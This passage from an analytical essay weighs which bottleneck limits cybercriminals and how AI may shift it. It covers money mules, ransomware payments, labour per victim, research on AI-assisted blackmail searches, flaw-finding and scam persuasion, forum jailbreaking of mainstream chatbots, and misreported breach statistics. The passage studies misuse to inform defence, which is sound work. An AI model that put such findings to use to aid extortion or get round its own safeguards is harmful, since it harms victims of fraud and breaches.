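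But at 26 mules per robbery, they would also need 325,000 mules. Krebs's objection therefore weakens the claim about who loses money more than the claim about what limits the thieves. Businesses were richer targets with less protection, but gangs still needed mules to get the money out of the country.

### How cryptocurrency changed the payment problem

Ransomware is a more serious challenge to this case, because the payment itself doesn't need a mule. A bank thief needs one because the account holder never agreed to the transfer. A ransomware victim sends the money deliberately, and no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. According to Moneyness' *Why do ransomware gangs like bitcoin* (2021), gangs chose bitcoin because nobody can block the payment, rather than for its anonymity. One of its examples is the $1.14 million that the University of California San Francisco paid the Netwalker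 gang.

Colonial Pipeline paid DarkSide nearly $5 million after the 2021 attack, and Weaver reports that the gang took $90 million in half a year. Older payment methods can't easily handle such sums. Weaver calculates that $5 million in $100 bills weighs about 110 pounds. Sending it through money mules, $9,000 at a time, would take more than 550 transfers. Weaver also argues that even a corrupt bank would refuse to process ransoms for fear of losing access to the financial system.

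An earlier wave of ransomware, in 2012 and 2013, stayed small. Its gangs demanded a couple of hundred dollars from individuals, payable in bitcoin or with prepaid cards called MoneyPaks. Bitcoin was too inconvenient for most victims, and Green Dot, which issued the cards, tightened its controls under pressure from FinCEN and Congress.

Collecting large payments became easier, and criminals' takings rose enormously, which supports the claim that getting paid had been holding them back. This change also means the old argument about money mules no longer describes how extortionists get paid.

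Cryptocurrency was only one of the causes. Bitcoin already existed during the small wave of 2012 and 2013, and later gangs switched from targeting individuals to targeting companies that could pay millions. They were also selling data back to its original owners. Schneier and Weaver (2021) point out in *How to Cut Down on Ransomware Attacks Without Banning Bitcoin* that this earns more than selling it to somebody else, because nobody values data more than its original owner.

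### Where the limit may have moved

Defenders of the view can reply that cryptocurrency moved the limit to two other steps, getting the victim to agree to pay and laundering the coins. The first step applies to extortion but not to emptying someone's account, which doesn't require the victim's consent.

MITRE's *Breaking the Ransomware Cycle* (2021) supports the point about consent. It attributes the growth of ransomware partly to victims' stronger incentives to pay promptly, and recommends policies to change those incentives. If victims' greater willingness to pay helped ransomware grow, reducing that willingness could limit it.

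Laundering limits extortionists less than the supply of money mules limited bank thieves. A bank thief has to move the money before anybody notices the theft, but an extortionist can hold the cryptocurrency until a launderer is available. Slow laundering may therefore delay a gang's income without reducing the number of attacks, unless the gang needs the cash to pay staff and suppliers.

Victims' reluctance to pay also limits gangs less than a shortage of money mules does. Once every mule is busy, another stolen login is worth nothing, but takings from extortion can keep growing even when few victims pay. Suppose gangs extort 1,000 victims and 28% of them pay an average of $200,000, which brings in $56 million. If the number of victims rises to 1,500 and the payment rate and average payment stay the same, takings rise to $84 million. With the same average payment, they stay flat only if the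 payment rate falls to about 19%.

So the modern version of the view also depends on the claim that more attacks make victims less likely to pay or reduce how much they pay. The weariness Coveware described among large companies would have this effect, and so would better backups, if companies prepare them as attacks become common.

### What the view predicts about AI

Florêncio and Herley argued in 2010 that a small reduction in stolen accounts would not reduce fraud while thieves had more accounts than they could empty. By the same reasoning, stealing more accounts would not increase it. Suppose thieves have 1 million stolen logins and 100 money mules, each of whom can pass on $8,100. The thieves can take $810,000. If AI triples the number of logins but not the number of mules, they still take $810,000, and each login is worth less.

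If getting paid is the limit, AI should lead to more intrusions and cheaper stolen access, but little growth in what attackers earn. Recent figures roughly fit this prediction. The average price of access fell by more than two-thirds between early 2023 and early 2026, and ransom payments were roughly flat in 2025. However, a shortage of skilled labour could produce the same pattern.

The number of victims gangs extort helps distinguish the two explanations. When access gets cheaper, that number should barely rise if labour is the limit. If payment is the limit, it should rise while the average victim pays less, either because fewer pay or because ransoms shrink. The 50% rise in leak-site claims in 2025 fits a payment limit better, but those claims are a weak measure of attacks, and affiliates may have found ways to extort more victims in the same hours.

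AI would have a much larger effect on takings if it eased the payment step. Recruiting a mule mostly means persuading someone with a plausible job offer and a reason to hurry, and criminals already use AI to deceive people on a large scale. A tool that helped them find and manage more mules would have increased takings in the bank fraud that Florêncio and Herley studied, even without more stolen passwords.

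Harm could also grow while criminals' takings stayed flat. Victims have to repair their systems whether or not they pay, and Weaver estimates that the Viagra spammers, who grossed about $100 million a year, caused at least ten times as much damage. The difficulty of getting paid doesn't restrain attackers who only want to destroy. Florêncio and Herley thought it was good news that hackers had turned from sport to profit, because getting away with money is much harder than "simply smashing things up".

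## The case that human labour per victim is the limit

Working through one company's network can take a skilled person days, and negotiating a ransom can take weeks. On this view, criminals run out of people to do this work before they run out of networks they can get into or victims who would pay. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the cost of labour and exploit development limits the number of attacks, and that vulnerable targets are plentiful. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Trained attackers are scarcer, partly because legal software jobs reward the same skills. The ransomware group Conti advertised jobs that required considerable knowledge and training.

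The gangs' job vacancies are better evidence that labour is the limit than the surplus of badly defended companies is, because a gang has little reason to hire if it can't make money from more attacks. The surplus counts against the idea that breaking in is the limit, but a shortage of paying victims would leave the same surplus.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

The theory comes from Cormac Herley, who also helped develop the argument about money mules. Herley (2010) asked in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* why most internet users escape harm despite neglecting basic precautions. His answer depends on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of targets.

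When an attack is scalable, doubling the number of targets less than doubles the cost, and often barely changes it. Sending 10 million phishing emails costs little more than sending 5 million. Herley told a workshop that with such attacks "you attack everyone as often as possible," according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010). A non-scalable attack, such as researching an employee to write her a convincing email, takes a person's effort for each target, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

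A non-scalable attack makes money only if

chance of success × average amount taken from each successful victim > cost per target

Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the cost of an attack has to include finding suitable victims and turning access into money. If a criminal spends 20 hours on each target and values his time at $25 an hour, each target costs him $500. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, he has to take more than $10,000 per victim on average to make a profit, which rules out most private individuals.

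An attacker who works on each target individually also has to earn more than he would by attacking everyone. Herley uses a spam campaign in which 350 million emails brought in $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the emails also cost $2,800. That money would pay for an hour's work, at the US minimum wage, on each of 386 people. To match the spammer's takings, the attacker working on individual targets would need to earn about 900,000 times as much per person attacked.

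More persuasive emails help, but seldom enough to make targeting profitable. In one experiment, generic phishing emails deceived 16% of recipients and personalised ones deceived 72%, or 4.5 times as many. Real spam does far worse than 16%, which leaves more room for improvement, but a targeted attacker usually also needs richer victims. The spammer can't afford to personalise emails either, because even a 4.5-fold increase in sales would cover an added cost of at most about $0.00003 an email.

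Richer victims are useful only if the attacker can recognise them. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. Herley calculates that the attacker must find a trait 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, despite decades of research.

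Most people therefore never face an individual attack, even if one would succeed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that a pet's name may occasionally unlock a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. There are also too few criminals to target everyone individually. Even if there were 2 million, each would have to cover 1,000 of the 2 billion people then using the internet.

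### Individual attention at machine prices

Herley assumes that only a person can supply individual effort. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that this is no longer true because of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. If AI cut the cost per target from $500 to $15 for the criminal in the example above, he would need only $300 from each successful attack instead of $10,000.

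They expect criminals to change which software they attack and what they do after getting in. Finding a flaw has a large fixed cost, so human attackers prefer programs with millions of users, even though these are the best defended. A cheap model could look for many easy flaws in programs that hardly anyone has examined. Once inside, ransomware works the same way on every victim because almost everyone wants their files back, but a model could read each victim's files and look for whatever that person would pay most to protect.

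Mistakes matter less here than in most uses of AI. If a tenth of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the criminal loses only about a tenth of the takings.

To test the second idea, Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt American energy company. They first searched for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% were real. The conventional search cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.

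They then looked for blackmail material, which no conventional tool can find because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of messages. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly identified a married options trader who was having an affair with a colleague. Searching the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars, or a few tens of dollars per employee, so a blackmailer who found only this secret would have to get several thousand dollars from the trader to break even.

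For the first idea, the team used a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to look for flaws in 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported problems in 54. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them severe. The search cost $270, or $90 for each severe flaw, not counting the researchers' time. Their labour was still needed because the model could not yet build working attacks to check its own reports.

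The experiments didn't test whether anyone would pay, the step that matters most for income, because nobody received a threat. For the blackmail search, the researchers also assumed that the attacker had already broken in. They judged their attacks still too expensive to be profitable but expected this to change soon. They cited an estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. Even a tenfold fall would cut the cost of the Enron search to a few hundred dollars.

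Cheaper models don't make victims more willing or able to pay. Blackmailers of private individuals could run into the payment problems that helped keep early ransomware small.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) extends the argument to companies. Its research prototype used about $0.70 worth of AI per attack, which the paper argues would make it profitable to extort victims too small to cover a skilled team's wages. But the $0.70 covers only the AI. The average foothold cost $439 in early 2026, more than 600 times as much, so access might become the main expense for a gang that had automated its labour.

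### The dull work

Much of the labour behind cybercrime is routine. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed people who ran booter services, which flood a target with traffic for a fee, and studied posts from criminal forums. The interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance and support. They rented and configured servers, moved them when hosting companies shut them down, and answered customers who couldn't make the service work.

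This work limits crime when the people who do it quit. Competent server managers were in short supply, and a service that lost one could quickly lose its reputation and customers. Several interviewees described burning out from boredom. One had spent his time scanning for usable machines and filtering the results every few hours. Services resell each other's capacity, so the damage can spread. One provider said 70% of his capacity came from other sites.

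Not all of this labour is scarce. Forum moderators often earned around $20 a month or worked for nothing, which suggests that replacements were easy to find. By the price test, using AI to moderate forums would save little money, but using it to manage servers might relieve a shortage.

Collier and colleagues found that a lack of technical skill had generally kept the groups from automating the work. AI could supply some of that skill. But the interviews covered only booter services, whose administrators serve many paying customers rather than working on one victim at a time. The closest parallel in ransomware is the customer support that gangs give victims to persuade them that paying is worthwhile.

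Fraud provides clearer evidence of labour spent on each victim. In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks or months befriending someone online before persuading them to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds that run these scams. Most were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. Because building trust takes so long, workers dropped people who seemed too poor or too wary, much as Herley's theory predicts.

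Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could do this part of the work. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a person and an AI model, believing both were human. They complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the person's. The sample was small and no volunteer was asked for their savings, but the result suggests that AI can do the most labour-intensive stage of the scam well.

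### One shortage behind several steps

AI matters most at the start of the attack chain if the limit is getting in, and at the end if it is getting paid. A shortage of labour can affect the whole chain, because the same people may have to work through the network, sort the stolen data and negotiate. A model that reads documents well could help with all three. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that AI agents will explore a compromised system, identify what is valuable and tailor the attack to the victim.

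In the earlier capacity model, each step had its own separate capacity. Here, the gang's staff can move freely between steps and share 4,000 working hours a year. Each victim takes 120 hours of network work, 30 of sorting data and 50 of negotiation, so the gang can handle only 20 victims a year, although it still has 50 footholds.

| What AI improves | Hours per victim | Victims per year |
|---|---|---|
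| Nothing | 200 | 20 |
| Negotiation takes half as long | 175 | 22 |
| Network work takes half as long | 140 | 28 |
| All three take half as long | 100 | 40 |
| All three take a tenth as long | 20 | 50, the number of footholds |

Saving time on any task now raises the number of victims. Faster negotiation helps even though negotiation was never the slowest stage, because it frees people to attack other networks. In the last row, the staff have time for 200 victims, but they have only 50 footholds, so getting in has become the limit.

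The benefit shrinks if people can't change jobs. In the scam division that Gressel and colleagues examined, the other 13% of the staff, about 39 people, included managers, launderers, technicians and the senior operators who took the victims' money. If AI replaced everyone else and the freed workers could fill these roles, the division could handle almost eight times as many victims. If they couldn't, and the people already in them were fully occupied, it could handle no more than before, though its wage bill would fall.

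Each percentage point cut from the human share of the work also raises a gang's capacity by more than the one before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one real intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work. If AI did that share of all a gang's work, the same staff could handle five to ten times as many victims. Going from 90% to 99% would allow another tenfold increase, if nothing else became the limit.

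### What would limit attackers next

If human labour per victim stopped being the limit, something else would probably take its place. One candidate is how much victims can afford. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts largely agreed that ransoms from companies with $10–50 million in revenue depend on the victim's finances, backups and insurance rather than the attacker's sophistication. AI might help a gang find more damaging documents or estimate what a company can pay, but it can't give the company more money to pay with. Gangs that automate their work may therefore have to move on to smaller victims, who can pay less.

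Competition could also reduce what each attack earns. Herley argued that mass attacks turn stolen goods into commodities and drive down their value. If tailored attacks took as little labour as mass attacks, many criminals would make them, and a victim has less reason to pay one gang to keep quiet when others may hold the same secret. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) describes falling profits per unit in some forms of cybercrime, which push criminals to operate at ever larger scale. It also found almost no discussion on criminal forums of using AI to scale up most existing types of cybercrime, including ransomware. This counts against the labour view, since criminals short of labour should want to save it, though the most capable gangs may not discuss their methods on forums.

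Defenders would respond too. Herley notes that scalable attacks attract countermeasures because they are conspicuous. A tailored attack on one company may escape notice, but a million of them would be harder to hide, and the NCSC has already found agentic attack frameworks easy to detect. Murphy and Stone doubt that this will protect poorly defended companies soon enough. Many have spent little on security because they didn't expect anyone to bother attacking them, and they tend to increase their spending sharply only after a successful attack.

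## What attackers have used AI for

What criminals use AI for is some evidence of which bottleneck limits them. If they are short of ways into networks, they should use AI mainly to find flaws, write exploits and deceive staff. If they are short of labour, they should use it for the slow work inside each network and for negotiating with victims afterwards. If too few victims pay, they should use it for extortion and laundering. But people also use a tool for whatever it happens to do well, so a gang that badly needs launderers may still use a chatbot mostly to write code.

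The evidence comes from criminals' conversations, from the records of a company whose AI they used, and from claims about AI's part in breaches.

### What people on criminal forums talk about

Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas, of the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, studied the conversations for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning over 15 years. Anyone can join these forums, which cover video-game cheating, romance scams and get-rich-quick schemes as well as hacking.

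A search for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" found 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. Of these, 97,895 began in or after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Many of these have little to do with generative AI, because the search terms included common words such as "model".

Hughes and colleagues read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics their software had identified. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about "vibe coding", having an AI write software while paying little attention to the code. The vibe-coding threads made up four-fifths of the sample, but the researchers warn that these threads alone give a "wholly misleading" picture. Other uses of AI were far more common in the random threads.

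The researchers compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the Stand-Alone Complex, named after an anime series, one person can buy a package of AI agents that do most of the work specialists in a crime gang now divide among themselves. That would largely remove the labour limit. In the Vibercrime future, chatbots help with code and routine administration. More people can take part and each group needs fewer staff, but criminals still make money in the same ways.

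Events up to the end of 2025 fell short of even the second future. AI had caught on mainly in trades that already relied on automation and earned very little per unit. Spammers who fill websites with cheap articles to collect advertising money were losing visitors to chatbots and Google's AI summaries, and responded by using AI to produce more pages. Others used it to make social media bots less predictable and harder for platforms to spot. Some sold AI-generated e-books, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. Much of this still took manual work, such as editing the text and introducing automated posts slowly enough to avoid a ban.

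Romance scammers used AI to write messages, fake pictures and clone voices, with mixed results. One forum user thought a complicated question would expose an AI handling the chat, although volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' experiment trusted the AI more than the person. Other users complained that victims had become warier or had turned to chatbots for romance. Some advised sellers of sexual content to advertise that a real woman was replying and to charge more. These comments suggest a shortage of people willing to pay. Making messages easier to produce can't fix that shortage and may make it worse.

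Beginners gained little from AI because they could already download working scripts, while code from a chatbot often failed in ways they couldn't diagnose. People who could already program found AI useful for looking up errors and writing routine code, often for their legitimate jobs. The study found no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to discover a new vulnerability. These findings are evidence against the idea that AI had already enabled many newcomers to hack.

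Forum users' estimates of how much time AI saved them are weak evidence. Hughes and colleagues cite an early-2025 experiment in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it.

The researchers also found no market for AI services that would set up servers, manage networks of infected computers or cash out the proceeds. They argue that if such tools worked, somebody would have sold them or written a tutorial, since forum members gain money and status that way. But people may also stop discussing a method because it works and they no longer need to. The researchers suggest this is why threads about using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined. However, spammers first went through a burst of shared experiments, and the study found no such burst for hacking.

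The findings apply to the open underground. Invitation-only groups, organised gangs and states are largely missing from the data, and some open communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord. The data also end nine months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC dated to September 2026.

### The market for criminal chatbots

From early 2023, sellers on the forums advertised "Dark AI", chatbots that would supposedly answer any criminal request. The best known was WormGPT. Security companies and journalists gave them a lot of attention, but most forum members who mentioned them asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had used one to learn hacking or build a working tool.

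The products often added little to existing AI. When the developers of one widely reported chatbot withdrew it in 2024, they admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a freely available model, and that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT (tricking it into ignoring its safety rules). An earlier study that the researchers cite traced 212 criminal AI services to only eight underlying services.

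Interest in Dark AI declined after early 2024, and forum members turned to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. By the end of that year, they were complaining that new jailbreaks usually stopped working within a week. Jailbreaks keep working on a model that runs on the user's own computer, because its maker can't update it remotely, but at the time such models were slower and much less capable. The researchers conclude that safety rules held back large-scale use by beginners, even though individuals could get around them. This protection weakens as downloadable models improve.

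Forum members actively traded accounts for ordinary chatbots, partly because they kept hitting usage limits. They seem to have valued cheap access to a good general model more than access to a specialised criminal one. The market for criminal AI tools is therefore a poor measure of criminal AI use, since it leaves out criminals who use ordinary subscriptions.

One service that did find buyers, offered in 2023, turned photographs of real women into fake nudes, at $1 for one picture or $40 for 50. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to see whether safety rules work, because customers would have no reason to pay if any chatbot would make the images.

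### What 832 banned accounts asked for

A company that runs an AI model can see what its users request, including those who never post on a forum. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein, of Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts the company had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, producing 13,873 observations.

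| What the account used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69.0% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help building tools and keeping them hidden, which an attacker can do before choosing a victim. Users counted as collecting data may not have broken into anything either, since that category could include requests to write malware that copies files. Only 54 accounts used Claude to spread through a network.

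The low figure for lateral movement doesn't show that attackers had little use for AI at that stage, because nobody knows how many of the 832 ever had a network to move through. If only 108 did, half of them used Claude for it. The figures therefore can't confirm that getting in is the hard part, although they seem to fit that view and resemble Google DeepMind's estimate that preparing the weapon is the largest share of an attack's cost.

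The table also couldn't have shown much about how attackers get paid, because Anthropic's team sorted everything into ATT&CK's categories, which barely cover payment. Requests for Claude to estimate what a victim could afford, or to write job advertisements for money mules, would barely show up in these figures.

### What the risk scores measure

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. An account with 25 points for the user, 25 for the model's contribution and none for impact, because there is no sign of a victim, would score 50. Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, as the funnel model does, so a zero for any one of them would make the total zero.

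Anthropic chose to calculate the score by addition so that its staff would notice someone who had built dangerous malware but not yet used it. That makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate, but it also means that a high score does not predict a successful attack, as the team acknowledges.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise. The choice of accounts may also explain part of it, because the team included only those with enough detail to map. For example, suppose 33 of 100 accounts in the first half were medium risk or higher. If the second half again included 33 such accounts but only 26 low-risk ones with enough detail, the share would rise to 56% with no increase in the number of dangerous users.

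The requests themselves also seem to have changed. Requests related to listing the accounts on a system rose by 8.9% between the two halves, and those for automatically sending out stolen data rose by 6.2%. Requests for developing capabilities fell by 12%, and those for phishing fell by 8.6%. Attackers list accounts and send out data after getting in, so AI use seems to have moved somewhat further along the attack chain. The shift was modest, and the typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves.

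The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring weights such techniques heavily, which may explain part of the gap. The number of techniques an account used was a poor predictor of its score. One espionage group that ran much of its campaign through Claude scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, the same number as some low-risk accounts.

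All of these accounts belonged to people whom one company caught. The data leave out criminals who used other companies' models or ran their own, and those who split their work into harmless-looking requests. Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, a tool for programmers, which may be one reason writing malware ranks so high.

Anthropic reports that more people of low or moderate skill were using AI in live operations, whereas the forum study found that beginners gained little. Both could be right, because the forum data stop in December 2025, three months before Anthropic's, and people who ask a chatbot for free hacking lessons differ from people who pay for a coding agent. Anthropic also recorded attempts, which can increase even if most of them fail.

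### Old techniques

Verizon worked with Anthropic on a similar analysis for its 2026 breach report, covering 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The two analyses share a source and cover nearly the same dates, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that the typical user asked for help with 15 techniques. Fewer than 1% of users were rated high or critical risk. Combined with Anthropic's figures, this implies that medium-risk accounts made up almost all of the increase from 33% to 56%.

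Verizon also tested how novel the techniques were by counting, for each one, the known malicious programs in MITRE's catalogue that already used it. The median technique had 55, and under 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Among the techniques for getting in, the most common was phishing, also a familiar one, which made up 44% of the AI-assisted activity, according to theCUBE Research.

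Verizon concluded that AI was mostly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". There is good evidence that defenders know how to detect these techniques, but the evidence that AI is automating and scaling them is weaker, because a count of techniques doesn't measure time or cost. For example, a technique with 55 known examples would still have 55 if Claude cut the job from a week to an hour.

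The test would also miss a new way of combining old techniques. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI that decides by itself what to do next, and they consider this autonomy the most important difference between the espionage group and ordinary users. On the labour view, it is also the most important change, however unoriginal the individual techniques are.

Verizon warned that its assessment might already be out of date because AI is progressing rapidly, as Devdiscourse reported in *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*.

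### How 84% of victims became 84% of attacks

The records from forums and from Anthropic describe people who may never have broken into anything. The largest numbers come from claims about breaches, which concern attacks that succeeded.

In October 2026, CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The figure came from a survey for Semperis (2026), a company that helps organisations withstand and recover from attacks. According to the article's first sentence, 84% is the share of surveyed victims who had experienced ransomware attacks in which criminals exploited AI, not the share of attacks.

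The difference matters because many of the victims had been attacked more than once. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the survey covered 1,200 IT and security staff at organisations hit by ransomware, and that 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. Suppose that out of 100 victims, 69 suffered three attacks each and 31 suffered one, for a total of 238. If 84 of the victims each had exactly one attack that involved AI, then AI was involved in 35% of the attacks.

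Even the 84% measures what victims believe. They see a fluent email, a fast intrusion or an unfamiliar program, any of which a skilled person could have produced without AI. The sample may also be unusual. Pogorelec reports that 59% of respondents said their organisation had paid a ransom, nearly twice the rate in Verizon's data, though an organisation attacked several times has more occasions to pay.

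Other surveys give very different numbers. In one, two-thirds of ransomware victims thought AI had made the attack more effective (Palmer, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). IBM's annual study of data breaches found that just over a quarter of organisations "reported experiencing AI-generated attacks". IBM's study covers more than ransomware, which explains some of the gap but probably not all. "AI-generated" is also a stricter description than "exploited AI", which could include using AI only to translate an email.

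IBM's figure changed as people repeated it. The headline of the company's own release, *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), makes a factual claim about breaches, but the text describes what 22% of British organisations reported experiencing. Security Management wrote in *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) that attackers had used AI to carry out one in four breaches, up 56% in a year. The 56% appears to be the relative increase in that share, because IBM's earlier figure was 16%, according to TechCentral.ie, and a 56% increase on 16% gives 25%. Some of that rise could come from victims who have read more about AI and are quicker to suspect it.

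A month after the Semperis survey, Coker (2026), in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, reported that Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI expected techniques to change significantly over the next year. This seems to conflict with the claim that AI had already played a large part in most ransomware attacks, since specialists might then be expected to say that ransomware had already changed. The two claims can both be true if criminals had so far used AI for chores, such as drafting and translation, that leave the attack itself much as it was.

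### A withdrawn paper and a misread percentage

A 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management had already reported a similar number, attributing 80.83% of recorded ransomware events to attackers who used AI. MIT researchers and executives of Safe Security, a security company, co-wrote it. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after specialists ridiculed it, as TechRadar reported in *Well, that is awkward*.

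The critics mainly complained that nobody could tell how the paper classified attacks as involving AI. The paper even referred to malware projects that had been inactive for years, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. If the rule for counting is unclear, even a figure given to two decimal places is unreliable.

Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher who led the criticism, argued that firms which investigate breaches keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices (quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). This is a good reason to doubt that AI had changed how attackers got in, but a weaker reason to think they weren't using AI at all, because a stolen password looks the same in the victim's logs whether a person or an AI agent enters it.

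Verizon's figure of 31% for breaches that began with the exploitation of a software flaw has also been misreported as a measure of AI use. It counts breaches by how attackers got in, whether or not they used AI. Three days after Verizon published its report, Thailand's national cyber response team presented the 31% as AI's share in the full title of its summary, *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Devdiscourse reported in a headline that "AI-related data breaches" had overtaken stolen credentials.

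Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), announced that 31% of breaches start with exploitation "in an AI world", right after a paragraph about how AI is reshaping security. This makes it easy to wrongly attribute the 31% to AI.

### What would establish AI's part in a breach

The best evidence that attackers used AI is a record of the instructions they gave it. An AI company may have that record and may be able to match it to a victim, as Anthropic did for the espionage campaign. Investigators may also recover an AI agent's work log from an attacker's server, or find malware that contacts a model while it runs. Polished writing and speed are much weaker evidence.

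Such a record also has to be about the breach in question. Munera mentions VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days. VoidLink shows that AI can develop malware quickly, but a company that finds it on its network still doesn't know whether AI directed the intrusion. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities after attacks*, reported AI-automated attacks by a ransomware group called 3AM. That claim is about the attacks themselves, but one group's campaign can't show how common such attacks are.

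To measure how common AI use is in breaches, investigators would need a representative set of breaches, a written rule for what counts as AI involvement, and a category for cases where they can't tell, which would probably be large. If they examined 200 breaches, found clear traces of AI in 20, ruled it out in 30 and couldn't decide about the other 150, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 85%. Leaving out the unknown cases, as Verizon does when it calculates its percentages, would give 40%.

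Even if investigators knew that an attacker had used AI, they wouldn't know how much it had helped. A gang might have written the same email or found the same server without it, only an hour later. To measure the difference, investigators would have to compare gangs that adopted AI with similar gangs that didn't. If adopters go from 20 victims a year to 32 while the others go from 20 to 26, AI may account for about six of the adopters' 12 extra victims, provided the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Investigators would also have to record the hours spent on each victim, to see which step AI had made easier, and the ransoms collected, to see whether the gang earned more as a result.

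## Finding weaknesses and getting in

Criminals who will take almost any victim can get in fairly easily, because many organisations leave known flaws unfixed and many passwords leak. It is harder for spies who want to get into one well-defended organisation, and for thieves who want to rob hundreds of companies before a fix exists. AI that finds new flaws could help these spies and thieves much more than it helps an ordinary ransomware affiliate.

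### How breaches began in 2025

Exploiting software flaws was attackers' most common way in, according to both Verizon and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The two companies disagree about the other routes.

| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% (email or text) | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception | 6% (pretexting) | 11% (voice phishing) |
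| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| A foothold from another group | not listed | 10% |
| Compromised websites and malicious adverts | not listed | 8% |

In Verizon's data, exploited flaws had been the way in for 20% of breaches a year earlier. Stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13% and lost first place, though the figure would have been 16% under the previous year's categories. Counting use after the break-in as well, attackers used stolen credentials in 39% of breaches. In Mandiant's cases, exploits have been the most common way in for six years, while email phishing fell sharply, from the starting point for 22% of intrusions in 2022 to 6% in 2025.

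Some of the disagreement comes from how the reports categorize intrusions. When a broker breaks in and passes the foothold to a gang, Mandiant records the gang's intrusion as "prior compromise", regardless of how the broker got in. Suppose 10 of 100 intrusions began with such a foothold, and brokers had gained four of those footholds through phishing emails. Counting those four as phishing would raise email phishing from 6% to 10%. Verizon counts the first action it can establish, so similar cases may appear in its data as phishing or exploitation.

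The victims differ too. Mandiant's clients can afford specialist investigators and probably filter their email better than many of the smaller firms in Verizon's data.

How often each entry method appears also depends on the mix of attacks a company investigates. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, 30% began with access another group had already gained, 27% with an exploit and 20% with automated password guessing. In its cases involving cloud services, voice phishing was the most common method at 23%, and exploits accounted for only 6%. A company that investigated more cloud cases would therefore rank voice phishing higher, even if no attacker had changed methods.

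### How soon attackers use a flaw

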